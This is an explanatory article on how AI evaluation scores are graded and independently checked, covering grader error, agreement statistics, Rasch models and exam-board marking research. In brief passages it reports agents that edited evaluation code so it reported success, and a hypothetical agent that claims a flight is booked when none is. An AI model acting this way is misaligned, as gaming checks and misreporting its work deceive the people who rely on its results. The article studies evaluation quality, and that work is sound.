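# Independent review of grading and scoring in AI evaluations

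## How AI evaluations are scored and what an outsider can check

An AI evaluation tests an AI system by giving it tasks and scoring its outputs. Developers publish the scores when they release a model, and the scores influence decisions about release, funding and deployment. The grader that judges the outputs may be an answer key, a test program, another language model or a person. Graders make mistakes, and a grading mistake raises or lowers the score just as a real change in the system would.

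In an independent review of grading, a third-party reviewer (a person or body that is neither the developer nor the customer of the evaluation) looks for such mistakes. School examining boards and the bodies that accredit laboratories have procedures for the same problem, but the practice is new in AI. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), a chapter of a US government report, gives the usual reason for wanting an outsider: organisations that evaluate themselves may be more forgiving than an external evaluator. It also acknowledges that insiders have better access to the relevant material. An outside reviewer can check only what the insiders have recorded and are willing to share.

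### From task to published number

SWE-bench Verified is a collection of real bug reports from popular Python projects. For each task, the harness, which is the software and settings that run and score a model on a test, gives the model a bug report and tools for reading and editing files. The model works in steps, and the edited code is its output. The harness also keeps a transcript, the full record of the run with its prompts, tool calls, results and output. A test program then runs on the edited code, and the output scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. According to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, a solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the ones that already worked.

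A score depends on what the grader checks. An agent that books flights may end its run with the message "Your flight has been booked" when the database holds no reservation. The run would pass if the grader read the closing message and fail if the grader queried the database.

The harness repeats the procedure for every task, often several times because models behave differently from run to run, and then combines the marks. Suppose a system succeeds in 75% of its attempts at every task, and each task gets three attempts. The plain average is 75%. The chance that all three attempts succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. Evaluators publish all three kinds of figure, so the same marks can be reported as 42%, 75% or 98%. Readers can also interpret the plain average in two ways, as the success rate on these particular tasks or as an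 estimate of the rate on similar tasks outside the evaluation.

### Four kinds of grader

Grading with an answer key means comparing the output with a stored answer. This is fast and cheap, but it fails when a correct answer comes in an unexpected form. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grading had penalised "96.12" where the key held "96.124991…", that some tasks were ambiguous, and that others involved random processes whose results no one could reproduce exactly. The score rose to 95% after fixes and a switch to a less restrictive scaffold (the tools and prompts around the model), so only part of the increase came from the grading. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) attributes an underestimate of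 17% to overly strict numerical intervals.

Test programs can fail correct solutions and pass inadequate ones. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, found tests that looked for a script at a location the task description never mentioned, so an agent could do the task as described and still fail. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that the maintainers of the software projects would refuse to merge half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass. They also list agents that edited the evaluation code so that it reported success.

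When no program can verify an answer, evaluators use a grading model, a language model that marks the output against a rubric. It can mark free text at scale, but irrelevant features can affect its marks, such as which of two answers it reads first. Anthropic advises using a separate grading model for each quality on the rubric. This guards against the halo effect, in which a grader's overall impression influences marks it should give separately.

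Evaluators calibrate grading models against human graders, who also disagree with one another. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners marked the same 15 answers from the Thai bar examination on a scale of 0 to 10. One examiner's agreement with the other two was 0.38 and 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Three grading models averaged 0.71 among themselves. Most of the gap came from three answers to a single question that the regulations did not address. Without those answers, the examiners and the models were about equally consistent. The models' closer agreement also does not show that they were right, since models that learned from similar text may well make the same mistakes.

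### Scoring, instrument and comparability

A reviewer can ask whether the grader applied the scoring rules correctly, and separately whether the tasks and rules measure what the publisher claims. An evaluation can pass the first check and fail the second. METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, found several tasks that told the agent to reach a stated score but were graded on whether it exceeded that score. Models that followed the instruction lost the mark, and models that ignored it did better. Someone who marked those outputs again under the same rule would have confirmed every mark, because the fault was the mismatch between the instruction and the rule. Similarly, the unmergeable SWE-bench solutions did pass the tests, but the pass rate misleads anyone who reads it as the share of bugs an engineer would consider fixed.

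Two scores are comparable if they mean the same thing. Two scores of 70% may both be graded correctly and still mean different things, because a score also depends on the prompts and settings used to generate the outputs. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from government bodies of nine countries and the European Union in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, separates how a model generates outputs from how a grader evaluates them. Under this guidance, criteria, rubrics and graders should always be the same for all the models being compared. Prompts and settings can differ, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. Identical prompts could therefore prevent an evaluation from finding the best each model can do.

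### Random and systematic error

The effect of grading errors depends on whether they tend to go in the same direction. In the invented example below, two graders mark the same ten outputs out of 10. The top row shows the reference marks, which a reviewer treats as correct when checking a grader.

| Output | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
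| Reference mark | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 6.5 |
| Erratic grader | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Strict grader | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 |

Both graders are wrong by one mark on every output. The erratic grader marks too high as often as too low, so its average is right. The strict grader always marks too low, which examiners call severity, so its average is one mark too low.

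Random errors rarely cancel exactly, but their effect on the average shrinks as the number of outputs grows. If each error is independent and equally likely to be one mark up or one mark down, the average of n outputs is typically off by 1/√n, which is about 0.3 of a mark for ten outputs and 0.03 for a thousand. The strict grader's average is off by one mark in both cases. If the same grader marks two models, a uniform error like this doesn't change their ranking, but it can move a model across a fixed threshold. Errors that affect one model's outputs more than another's can also change the ranking.

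Running the same grader again does not expose a systematic error either. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 grading models, most of them choices between two answers. They measured position bias by showing each pair in both orders and recording how far one position's win rate was from 50%. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated themselves almost perfectly, with test–retest reliability above 0.95. But Qwen's position bias was 0.192, meaning that one position won about 69% of the time instead of 50%, and Gemini's was 0.125. A reviewer who looked only at repeatability would have counted both among the best graders in the set.

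### Agreement, kappa and correlation

The simplest way to compare a grader with reference marks is percentage agreement, the share of outputs on which the grader's mark matches the reference mark. For example, if a grading model has passed or failed 100 outputs and a reviewer has a reference mark for each, the percentage agreement is the number of outputs on which the two marks match.

| | Reference: pass | Reference: fail | Total |
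|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: pass | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Grader: fail | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

They agree on 80 + 5 outputs, or 85%. That sounds respectable until one notices that a grader which passed everything without reading it would also have reached 85%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Its formula is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement one would expect by chance, given how often each side awards a pass. Here p_e = 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.78, so κ = (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 0.32. The grader that passes everything gets a kappa of 0. Had passes and fails each made up half of the marks on both sides, the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70.

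So kappa depends on the mix of labels as well as on the grader. In safety tests, nearly all outputs may deserve the same label, and chance-corrected figures can then be low or unstable even though the graders seldom disagree. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) therefore reports raw agreement alongside them. Kappa also doesn't show whether a grader is too lenient or too strict. In the table, the grader wrongly passed ten outputs and wrongly failed five, which raised the pass rate from 85% to 90%. If those two numbers were swapped, the grader would be too strict by the same amount, but kappa would still be 0.32. A reviewer looking for bias can therefore learn more from the table than from kappa.

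Published kappas need careful interpretation. On MT-Bench, a set of paired answers with human preferences, Norman and colleagues report that 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Chance correction can hardly explain a gap that wide, because it would require a chance agreement of about 0.7, and evenly spread labels give at most 0.5. Their agreement figure leaves out pairs that humans called a tie, and if the kappa includes those pairs, much of the gap comes from the ties. Raw agreement still overstates a grader's reliability, but 85% agreement on another test won't necessarily correspond to a kappa of 0.48. Rankings also differed between tests. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 graders on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, where the labels record objective correctness.

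An overall agreement figure can also hide how much a grader's performance varies between criteria. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which tested replies to users who show signs of psychosis, three grading models reached kappas of 0.56, 0.68 and 0.75 against a human consensus. On individual criteria, the values ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. The choice of reference matters at least as much. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, cites a grading model that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of outputs and with the majority of experts on 51%.

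For marks on a scale, researchers often report a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely two sets of marks rise and fall together. Pearson's version multiplies each mark's distance from its own grader's mean by the corresponding distance for the other grader, adds up the products, and divides the sum by what it would be if the two sets of distances were perfectly proportional. Spearman's does the same with ranks. Because both use distances from each grader's own mean, an error that is the same on every mark does not affect the result. In the ten-output example, the strict grader therefore has a perfect correlation of 1.0 with the reference marks, while the erratic grader, whose average was right, has a Pearson correlation of 0.78.

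### Checking a developer's test, or running another

In *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes what outside assessors can do for its members. The paper distinguishes confirmatory assessment, which examines the tests the developer has run, from robustness assessment, in which outsiders test the model with methods they choose. Attempts to break a model's safeguards and METR's task suites for autonomous research both count as robustness assessment.

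Confirmatory assessment takes three forms:

- Replication testing runs key evaluations again, usually those with surprising results or results close to a danger threshold. It can require a near-identical version of the model and the exact prompts and rubrics, which the Forum admits are often hard to obtain.
- Methodology review runs nothing. Assessors study the test designs and ask, for instance, whether questions about pathogens measure the ability to make a weapon or only a knowledge of microbiology. Errors that appear only during a run escape them.
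- Holistic review follows the developer's argument from test results to a conclusion about safety. It relies on documents, which describe the intended design and may not match the system in operation.

Re-marking is a second, independent grading of outputs that already have a score. It has no heading of its own in this scheme, but it belongs with confirmatory assessment because it examines the developer's own test. Unlike replication, it keeps the outputs fixed, and this determines what it can find. In the earlier example, the grader passed 90 outputs where the reference passes 85. If someone runs the test again with the same grader, the leniency recurs and the two scores look reassuringly similar. If they run the model again and use a stricter grader, the scores should differ by five points on average. But even if every task is equally hard, chance variation in 100 new outputs gives that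 difference a standard deviation of nearly five points, so the reviewer could not tell leniency from chance. Re-marking the original outputs removes this variation and leaves only the difference between the two gradings. How informative that difference is depends on the quality of the reference marks.

A new test can answer questions that re-marking cannot, such as whether better prompts would have brought out more ability. But re-marking does not require access to the model, so it is possible even after the developer withdraws the model. It does require records, so Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include the grader's input, rubric and decision alongside the submission. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also tells evaluators to keep the logs of both the grading model and the model under test, and to validate a grading model against human judgements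 on a representative sample. This validation is much like re-marking, except that evaluators are checking their own grader.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) rated 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on a scale from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). Descriptions of procedure averaged 1.15, information about the evaluators' access and resources averaged 0.35, and information about how they were chosen and paid averaged 0.15. Some public leaderboards, including SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, have since begun to release logs alongside their scores. A reviewer can start regrading those results without the developer's help, as long as the logs contain what the grader saw.

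## The reference mark against which grading is checked

A reviewer can call a mark wrong only by comparing it with another mark. If a grading model gives an essay 6 out of 10 and a reviewer gives it 8, the model may be too strict or the reviewer too lenient. The comparison is evidence about the model only if there is a reason to trust the 8 more than the 6. A reference mark can come from one senior marker, a panel, the average of many markers, or a fact or proof that someone can verify.

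### Ways of setting the mark

England's exam boards mostly have a principal examiner set the marking standard for each paper, alone or with a few senior colleagues, and they call the resulting marks definitive. This is practical, because one person can settle disputes and the boards have a standard to teach before marking begins. But it also makes one person's habits part of the standard, so if the principal examiner is unusually hard on weak spelling, examiners who treat it normally will look lenient.

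A panel can correct one member's mistakes and quirks if the other members say when they disagree. *A study of hard-to-mark responses*, by Morin, Black and colleagues, describes meetings held for Ofqual, the regulator of school exams in England, at which examiners discussed disputed marks. In biology, the senior examiners argued with the principal examiner more or less as equals. In English language, they deferred to the principal examiner and were often reluctant to admit to a different mark unless it was close to the principal's. A panel that defers in this way can agree on a mark that only one member would have chosen alone.

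When marks are averaged, the markers can work separately, and errors in opposite directions cancel. Errors that all the markers share remain, which is a serious weakness when the markers are grading models. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), three grading models scored the outputs of 32 language models on 100 tasks. They ranked the 32 models almost identically, with a Spearman correlation of 0.99, but their marks for individual outputs had an average correlation of only 0.72. Sharing a rubric structure alone restored 62% of their total agreement. The paper's explanation is that the grading models write sophisticated critiques but base their marks on surface features they all respond to.

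Some questions have answers that don't depend on a marker's opinion. For example, a program called a proof checker can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language. Someone still has to decide whether the formal statement expresses the original question, just as someone has to check that an answer key is correct. Many tasks have neither a proof checker nor an answer key. *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (2025) tested language models on life cycle assessment, which estimates the environmental effects of products. Some problems in that field have no gold-standard answer, so the most a response can offer is a clear and appropriate argument.

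### The chance of receiving the definitive grade

*Marking consistency metrics*, an Ofqual report by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, estimates how often candidates receive the grade that the definitive marks would have given them. They used 16.4 million marks from summer 2017, nearly all for answers that senior examiners had already marked. For each question, they took the average and spread of the differences between the examiners' marks and the definitive mark, and added these up over a whole paper or qualification. They then calculated how likely errors of that size were to push a candidate across a grade boundary.

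| Subject | Single paper, average | Whole qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 87.5% | 96% |
| Physics | 80.5% | 88% |
| English literature | 51.0% | 58% |
| History | 50.9% | 56% |
| English language and literature | 44.6% | 52% |

For single papers, Rhead and colleagues list a possible warning threshold five points below each subject's average, so the table's figures are those thresholds plus five points. Dennis Sherwood, a critic of exam grading, calculated the figures for whole qualifications from Ofqual's data. These are higher because errors on different papers partly cancel and because the grade bands are wider. In every qualification, the chance of being within one grade of the definitive grade was above 95%.

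The think tank HEPI has published opposing views on these numbers. *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?* counts every grade that differs from the definitive grade as an error. *How reliable are exam grades?* objects that the definitive mark, which exam boards use for quality assurance, is only a proxy for the correct mark.

The objection is persuasive for English literature. A physics paper consists mostly of short questions with an objectively correct answer, while an essay may fall between two descriptions in the mark scheme, such as "clear knowledge" and "detailed knowledge". Ofqual's *11 things we know about marking and 2 things we don’t …yet* (2019) points out that if some examiners give the essay 7 and others 8, it is hard to call either mark an error. But the boards record only one definitive mark, so the calculation counts the other as a miss. Counting every legitimate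 mark as correct would make the chances somewhat higher, but nobody can say by how much without knowing what those marks are.

The width of the grades also matters. Suppose marking errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 marks, and a candidate's definitive mark is in the middle of a grade. If the grade is 12 marks wide, the candidate has a 95% chance of receiving it. If it is 6 marks wide, the chance falls to 68%, even though the marking is equally accurate. A candidate whose definitive mark is on a grade boundary has about a 50% chance in both cases.

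Still, careless marking is not necessarily rare. Tes, an education magazine, reported that reviews after the summer 2025 exams found marking errors in 38.8% of the 513,045 exam components they covered. Schools ask for reviews when they suspect a mistake, so the share among all components is probably much lower. For a candidate near a grade boundary, a legitimate difference of opinion between markers can matter as much as an error, because the grade depends on who marks the paper.

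### Why experienced examiners disagree

Morin and colleagues tried to separate error from legitimate disagreement. They recruited seven groups of experienced examiners, three in biology and four in English language, and gave each group 100 scripts that schools had sent for review. Each examiner marked 50 clean scripts and reviewed 50 others that still showed the original marks and annotations. The researchers then picked answers whose marks had spread or shifted, 64 in biology and 56 in English, and asked the examiners to explain the disagreement. Two researchers classified the causes, allowing more than one per answer, and a third settled their differences.

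| Cause of disagreement | Biology (of 64) | English language (of 56) |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner broke the marking rules | 21 | 15 |
| Examiner misread or overlooked something | 23 | 2 |
| Unclear what the candidate meant | 51 | 35 |
| Unclear what the mark scheme rewards | 15 | 48 |

In one biology answer, the candidate wrote "mindset" where the mark scheme had "psychological effects", and examiners disagreed about whether that was close enough. In the typical English case, an answer was strong in some respects and weak in others, and no description in the mark scheme fit it. More careful reading would remove the misreadings, but it can't clarify what a candidate left unclear or add a rule missing from the mark scheme. The researchers chose difficult scripts, so the counts don't show how common each cause is in ordinary marking.

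### One experienced marker against many inexperienced ones

If the principal examiner's judgment is only one of several reasonable ones, the average of junior examiners' marks might be a better reference. Data from OCR, one of the English exam boards, allow a direct comparison. They cover 10,786 scripts in 724 papers from 2015 to 2018. Each script had a definitive mark and marks from at least five assistant examiners, the most junior markers. Neither reference could be used to judge the other, so the analysis compared how closely each correlated with the candidates' results in other exams that summer.

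The average of the assistants' marks had a higher correlation than the definitive mark, by a little under 0.02 overall. In science and mathematics, the correlations were 0.793 for the average and 0.788 for the definitive mark. In a group made up largely of humanities subjects, they were 0.771 and 0.744. A single assistant did noticeably worse than the principal examiner and two did slightly worse, but three or more tended to do better.

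This supports averaging, with two reservations. Assistants may respond more to general ability, such as fluent writing, which would raise the correlation with other exams without making the marks a better measure of ability in the subject. Correlation also doesn't measure how severe the marking is, so the comparison can support using the average to rank candidates but not to decide how high the marks should be.

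Dickens, in *Half of English Literature exam papers not given 'correct' grade, Ofqual finds*, reports the less encouraging finding that marking every English exam twice would give only about one more pupil in 100 the "correct" grade. If "correct" means definitive here, as it does elsewhere in the article, the test could not have shown an average to be better than the senior examiner, because any departure from that examiner's mark counted as an error.

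The OCR data also suggest how closely two good references can be expected to agree. After adjustment for overall severity, the typical gap between the definitive mark and the assistants' average was

gap ≈ (1/12) × √(m₁² + m₂² + … )

where m₁, m₂ and so on are the maximum marks for each question. For an 80-mark paper with four 20-mark essays, this gives 3.3 marks. For 80 one-mark questions it gives 0.7. A reviewer who demanded agreement within one mark on the essay paper would be asking for more than these two references achieve with each other.

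### Expert disagreement about AI outputs

AI evaluators face the same difficulty when they use experts to validate a grading model. For *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, two experts and several grading models judged whether responses to 101 tasks met each criterion of a rubric. The experts' kappa with each other was 0.589, while the average kappa with the two experts was 0.605 for GPT-4.1 and 0.603 for o4-mini. These models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, so it is unclear whether the models, the experts or both were wrong where they disagreed.

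Experts, like grading models, can agree well on one criterion and poorly on another. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 examples of emotional support from language models. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.80 on the criterion Soothe, 0.69 on Reframe and 0.40 on Endorse (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64). Two grading models agreed with the average of the experts' ratings at between 0.63 and 0.72. On Endorse, the models agreed better with that average than the experts did with each other, but the paper warns against concluding that the models were better raters.

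Suppose two experts each give ratings equal to the true value plus an independent error of the same typical size, and their ratings correlate at 0.40. A perfect grader, which always gives the true value, would correlate at √0.40, or about 0.63, with one expert. It would correlate at √(0.80/1.40), or about 0.76, with the average of the two, because averaging removes some of the experts' errors. So a grader's correlation can rise because the reference is better, without any change in the grader, and even a perfect grader can have a mediocre correlation when the reference is one inconsistent expert.

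Results are even harder to interpret when they come from different groups of experts. The grading model in *HealMed* (2026), a multilingual medical test, had a concordance with medical experts of 0.77 in Thai, 0.56 in Chinese and 0.11 in Japanese, where 1 is perfect agreement. These figures are rough because there were only 15 questions per language. The Japanese result may reflect a poor grader or unusual expert ratings, and knowing how closely the experts agreed with one another would help to tell which.

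Disagreement puts a minimum on the errors in human labels if each question has one right answer. If two people disagree on 20 of 100 labels, at least one of them is wrong each time, so they have made at least 20 errors between them. The less accurate of the two is therefore right on at most 90. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) uses similar logic to set upper limits on experts' accuracy without an answer key. It cites an agreement rate of 80% among more than 5,000 human judgements on MT-Bench, which would imply an average error rate of at least 10% if every comparison had one right answer. The true error rate could be much higher, because two people who make the same mistake agree.

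### Who checks the checker?

*Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (2025) reports results from a shared competition for testing language models. On one dataset, an automatic evaluator gave expert-written reference answers an average score of 45.00 and the competing systems' answers an average of 77.78. This suggests that the evaluator failed, but only if we assume the experts' answers were better. If someone checks those answers, the same doubt applies to the person checking, so the objection is that the checking can never end.

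This objection is strongest against a strict hierarchy, in which the senior mark is right by definition. In practice, other examiners' marks can also be evidence about whether the senior mark is right. Rhead and colleagues had to treat every definitive mark as correct for their calculations, but they acknowledge that it may be wrong when most examiners agree on a different one. Such agreement is a reason for the principal examiner to reconsider the mark, though it doesn't prove that the majority is right.

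This works only if the marks are independent. In the study by Morin and colleagues, examiners who could see the original mark tended to keep it, and their marks varied less than those of examiners who marked blind. On some answers the blind marks were consistently higher or lower. A reviewer who sees the grader's score first may therefore confirm it simply because it was there. Blind marking prevents this, but both markers can still share a misconception they learned in the same training.

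Evaluators can also publish the experts' disagreement instead of reducing it to one label. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats such disagreement as part of what it studies, and cites earlier work showing that majority votes can erase important differences between annotators. For *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), six medical experts each annotated 200 answers, including 15 control items, and the researchers removed one expert as an outlier on the controls. The grading model's kappa with the experts was 0.649. Agreement on the controls can't distinguish a careless expert from one who was right when the others were wrong. Readers could see how much the removal affected the result if they had that expert's marks.

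A third reply is to replace the single true mark with a range. Ofqual has considered reporting exam results in the form "173 [+/- 4]", and a reviewer could similarly accept any mark from 7 to 8 for an essay that deserves either. The grader would no longer lose credit for a legitimate choice. But a grader that always gave such essays an 8 would pass every check and still raise their average mark by half a mark compared with a grader that split its marks evenly between 7 and 8. The reviewer therefore also has to check where in the ranges the grader's marks fall. Someone still has to set the ranges, too, so using them only reduces the regress.

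### When two references disagree about the same grader

Holmes, Morin and colleagues, in *Marking consistency studies*, checked examiners against both the principal examiner's marks and the median mark. For an OCR history paper at AS level, an exam usually taken at 17, they analysed the marks that a principal examiner and five other examiners gave to the same 100 scripts. The five marked higher than the principal examiner by an average of 11.24% of the available marks. The group's marks were on average 0.36% below the median of all six, so the median was about 9.7% above the principal examiner's marks.

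Suppose the paper is out of 100 and the principal examiner's marks average 50, so the median reference averages about 60. A grading model whose marks average 55 is five marks too lenient by the principal examiner's marks and about five too severe by the median. Adjusting it to match either reference would leave it about ten marks from the other. Both references are defensible. The principal examiner is responsible for the standard, while the median draws on six experienced examiners who had all marked the paper in the live exam. Holmes and colleagues suggest that the group may have misunderstood the standard, but they can't rule out that the principal examiner's own standard had shifted in the eight months or so since the live exam.

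## Systematic errors in marking

Severe graders give marks that are too low on average, and lenient graders give marks that are too high. Graders can also keep their marks too close to the middle of the scale, an error called bunching or centrality, so that good work gets too few marks and poor work too many.

A correlation misses bunching as well as severity, as these invented marks out of 100 show:

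| Output | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Passes at 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference mark | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 60 | 3 |
| Severe grader | 28 | 38 | 48 | 58 | 68 | 48 | 2 |
| Bunching grader | 50 | 55 | 60 | 65 | 70 | 60 | 4 |

Both graders' marks correlate perfectly with the reference marks and with each other. But the severe grader marks every output 12 marks too low, and the bunching grader halves every output's distance from the mean. Adding 12 marks corrects the severe grader's marks. The bunching grader already has the right mean, so a reviewer would have to double each mark's distance from it instead.

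The halo effect matters when a grader gives one output several marks. If a fluent but inaccurate answer deserves 9 out of 10 for clarity and 3 for accuracy, a grader swayed by the fluent writing might give it 6 for accuracy. Anyone using the marks to find the system's weaknesses would then underestimate the problem with accuracy. Marks for clarity and accuracy can also rise together because good systems are good at both, so a reviewer measuring the halo effect has to control for overall quality and check whether the marks are still correlated.

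Differential bias occurs when a grader's severity depends on which system produced the output, or on the output's style or subject. If two systems both deserve 70 and a grader takes 2 marks from the first and 8 from the second, its average severity is 5 marks. A reviewer who reports only that average will miss the false six-mark lead this gives the first system.

### The many-facet Rasch model

A grader's low average may come from severity, from poor outputs or from hard tasks. If all the graders mark the same outputs, their averages can be compared directly. If they mark different outputs, researchers often use the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates quality, difficulty and severity together:

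log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ_k

P_k is the probability that the grader gives mark k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the mark just below it. The left side is therefore the log odds of the higher of two adjacent marks. The terms on the right are:

- θ, the quality of the output;
- δ, the difficulty of the task or criterion, since high marks may be harder to earn for accuracy than for clarity;
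- ρ, the severity of the grader;
- τ_k, the difficulty of the step from mark k−1 to mark k, since going from 6 to 7 may take more improvement than going from 3 to 4.

Suppose the quality is 1.5, the task difficulty 0.5 and the step difficulty 0.2. For a grader with a severity of 0.3, the log odds are 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.5. The odds are e^0.5, or about 1.65 to 1, so when the grader gives one of these two marks, it gives the higher one 62% of the time. For a grader with a severity of 1.3, the log odds are −0.5 and the figure falls to 38%.

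Software estimates graders' severity and the quality of the outputs by finding the values that best fit all the marks. It can separate the two only if the graders' work overlaps. If one grader marks only system A and another marks only system B, a low average for B could come from the system or the grader, and no calculation can distinguish between them. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, therefore want several graders per output and enough overlap to connect all the graders. Even then, the marks only show how severe the graders are relative to one another, so a reviewer still needs a reference to judge whether they are too severe or too lenient overall.

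The model also makes assumptions that may be false. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) objects to the assumptions that all graders are equally consistent and that a grader's severity doesn't depend on the order in which it marks. Researchers can check how well the model fits. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits it separately to human and machine ratings of summaries, compares the predicted ratings with the actual ones, and checks that the graders used all five points of the scale.

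Adding a term to the statistical model for each combination of grader and type of output tests for differential bias. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) did this with nine language models that rated social media comments for hate speech, using a scale calibrated on human ratings. It estimated 126 terms, one for each model and each of 14 groups that the comments targeted, and 82 differed significantly from zero. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than their general severity predicted, while most rated comments about gay people as less hateful than predicted. Reversing the order of the questions also cut the odds that GPT-OSS 120B would choose the more hateful of two adjacent ratings by nearly half.

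They also found a fault in the rating scale that the agreement figures did not show. The nine models agreed closely on whether comments called for violence, but the estimated step difficulties were out of order, so a stronger response did not always require a more hateful comment.

### Correcting human labels

Human raters have the same habits, and their labels often serve as the reference for grading models. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the Rasch model to 6,312 ratings of news summaries that OpenAI had collected. Fifteen raters had marked the summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including several language models, human writers and a baseline that copied the first three sentences of each article.

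On the raw averages, T5 ranked highest among the language models, and a model trained on summaries of the same kind of news ranked second. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both and above the human writers. The raters who marked the leading human-feedback model were severe, and one of them also gave marks clustered near the middle of the scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw averages can lead developers to choose the wrong model.

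Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their work a proof of concept, and the new ranking is only weak evidence about which model was best. Many summaries had only one rater. Where two raters scored the same summary, their agreement was between 0.31 and 0.50 on weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted the Rasch model separately for each source, because they could not estimate it with the source as an extra term. Separate fits can have different zero points, which may account for part of any difference between two sources.

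Like averaging, this kind of correction can't remove an error that all the raters share, such as generosity to fluent summaries.

### An audit of twelve grading models

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) treats language models as examiners and measures their marking tendencies. The audit, an August 2026 preprint by an independent researcher, covers 2,377 student essays and 12 grading models from four providers, including five pairs of older and newer versions. Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data, although no outside party confirmed this timing.

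Of the essays, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which has five criteria worth 200 points each. The other 1,400 were English essays from ASAP, a public collection in which two trained raters marked every essay. Each grading model marked each essay at least three times. Claude Sonnet 4 marked only the Portuguese essays because its provider withdrew access during the study.

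On the 1,000-point ENEM scale, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them. The other ten models' averages were in between, all below the human scores. The most lenient and most severe models were 219 points apart on the same essays, but all 12 had correlations with the human scores between 0.47 and 0.56. Llama 4 Maverick and Sonnet 4.6 both had a correlation of 0.53, although Sonnet's marks averaged 149 points lower.

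The human scores for the Portuguese essays came from websites that correct practice essays. Each essay has only one set of scores, with no record of who gave them, so it is uncertain how far any model's scores were from those a proper examiner would give. The 219-point spread is more reliable because it comes from comparing the models with one another.

The English essays provide a better human comparison. The two trained raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the score range, while the highest and lowest of the 11 models' averages differed by 15% to 33%. Some of that contrast comes from comparing the extremes of 11 graders with a single pair, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. By that measure, the models' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the trained raters'.

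### Generalizability theory and repeated grading

Generalizability theory separates the variance of scores (their average squared distance from the mean) by source. It requires several graders to mark the same outputs, such as essays, more than once. Differences between the essays' averages across all graders mainly reflect quality, and differences between the graders' averages reflect severity. Variation among one grader's repeated marks for the same essay is random. The remaining variance comes from graders who are unusually generous or harsh to particular essays or prompts. The averages still contain some random variation, which the method subtracts from its estimates.

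For the Portuguese essays, Sunkavalli obtained this division:

| Source of variance | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Differences between essay prompts | 3.5% |
| Differences between essays on the same prompt | 56.7% |
| Grader severity | 16.7% |
| Severity that varies with the prompt | 1.0% |
| Graders' disagreement about particular essays | 14.3% |
| Repeated calls to the same grader | 7.8% |

These shares depend on the sample. If the essays were more similar in quality, for instance, a larger share would come from the graders. The shares also depend on temperature, which controls how random a language model's output is. Depending on the model, between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeated calls came from the temperature Sunkavalli had chosen.

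Repeating a grading call and averaging the results reduces only the last share in the table. In the audit, a typical call differed from the same model's long-run average for that essay by about 43 points. Averaging ten independent calls would divide this by √10, to about 14. But Sonnet 4.6's long-run average was 189 points below the human scores. Ignoring how this gap varied between essays, averaging ten calls would reduce the typical error only from about 194 points (√(189² + 43²)) to about 190 (√(189² + 14²)).

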